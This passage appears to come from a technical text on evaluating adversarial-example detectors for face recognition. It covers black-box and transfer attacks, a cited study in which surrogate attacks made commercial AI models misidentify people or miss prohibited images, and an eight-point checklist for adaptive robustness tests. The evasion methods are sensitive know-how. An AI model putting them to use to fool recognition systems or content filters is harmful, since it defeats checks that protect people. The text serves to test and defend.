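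The argument also applies to open-set search, where many of the people photographed have never enrolled and the right answer is either an enrolled person or "no match". If the detector examines only the submitted image, the search for x* doesn't depend on who has enrolled, so the same x* works for people who enrol later. But the conditions are harder to meet, because the system has to be right about everyone in the gallery at once. The result covers only decisions and does not imply that the embedding changes little. This extension is an inference from the proof, and experiments on faces are needed to show how useful it is in practice.

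### Attackers with limited knowledge or few attempts

A design should be judged on the assumption that attackers know exactly how it works, but many real attackers know less. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defences against adaptive attackers of different strengths who have partial knowledge but no access to the internals. A defence that fails against a fully informed attacker might still work against these attackers.

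Limiting attempts brings the clearest benefit. If someone attacking AmI had a 2.7% chance of success each time, three tries at a live system would give them about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once, and the failures would raise alarms. With a private copy of the detector, the same person could test images unseen until one worked, then submit only that image. An operator therefore gains more from a detector by keeping its exact scores private, limiting attempts and following up repeated alarms. Keeping the design private also helps, since even partial knowledge of the defence made attacks far faster in Theagarajan and Bhanu's tests.

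Keeping the network itself secret offers less protection. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used ordinary PGD on public image networks to attack six commercial AI models whose internals they could not see. Attacks meant to make the models misidentify people or overlook prohibited images had success rates from 22% to 100%. These models were not dedicated face recognition systems, and the attacks did not have to evade a known detector. The results still show that an attacker can find adequate surrogates for a commercial product without special access.

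It is unclear whether stability transfers as readily. An attacker could build a private stability check from common filters and a public face network, then look for images that pass it. Some smooth perturbations survive JPEG compression, which suggests that the attacker may not need to guess the exact filter. Still, a perturbation has to fool the hidden recogniser and also keep the hidden stability score low, so it can fail in more ways than an ordinary transfer attack.

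### What a credible adaptive test must contain

A stored set of transfer attacks is a first test that takes little compute. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built one called *RAID* for detectors of AI-generated images. They computed perturbations against seven detectors at once, and the resulting images reduced the performance of every other detector they tried. They say that a detector that fails this test is not robust, but that passing doesn't rule out failure against an attack designed for that detector. The attacks from the 2025 face recognition challenge are not an equivalent test for detectors because they targeted only recognisers.

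A detector that passes this screen needs an adaptive test. The failures above suggest what it should include for faces:

1. A complete description of the defence and the attacker. This covers the front end, transformations, thresholds and software, and also the attacker's goal, budget, knowledge and number of attempts. Carlini had to ask AmI's designers what budget they had in mind.
2. A single measure of success. An attack succeeds when the recogniser gives the wrong decision and the detector stays silent, at a stated false-alarm rate on clean faces. Separate rates can hide whether the same images achieved both.
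3. An objective that follows the detector's real score. The tester should try several objectives and a range of weights, since one poor choice can make the defence look strong. Where a stand-in is unavoidable, the tester should check that improving it also improves the real score.
4. Enough samples to deal with randomness. The tester should keep increasing the number until the result stops changing. For filters without useful gradients, the test should include both approximate gradients and attacks that use none.
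5. Repeated attempts. Restarts, different targets and Carlini's method of discarding failures all belong in the test, because an attacker with a copy of the system can use them.
6. The best attack on each photograph. If one attack succeeds on 60% of photographs and another on 50%, together they may succeed on anything from 60% to 100%. Reporting only the better average would understate the danger.
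7. A run with a very large budget. Success should approach 100%, since the attacker could then submit what is in effect a clean photograph of the target. If it does not, the attack is broken and its results at small budgets mean little.
8. A final image that passes through the whole system. The tester should save it as an ordinary file and run it through face detection, alignment and any compression, because some perturbations survive only on the exact crop that the attacker used.

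Any change to a filter, threshold or network calls for a new attack, as the dispute over AmI's settings illustrates. Even a test that meets all eight points can miss an attack that would succeed. Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks, so it is worth releasing the code and giving people who did not build the detector time to attack it.
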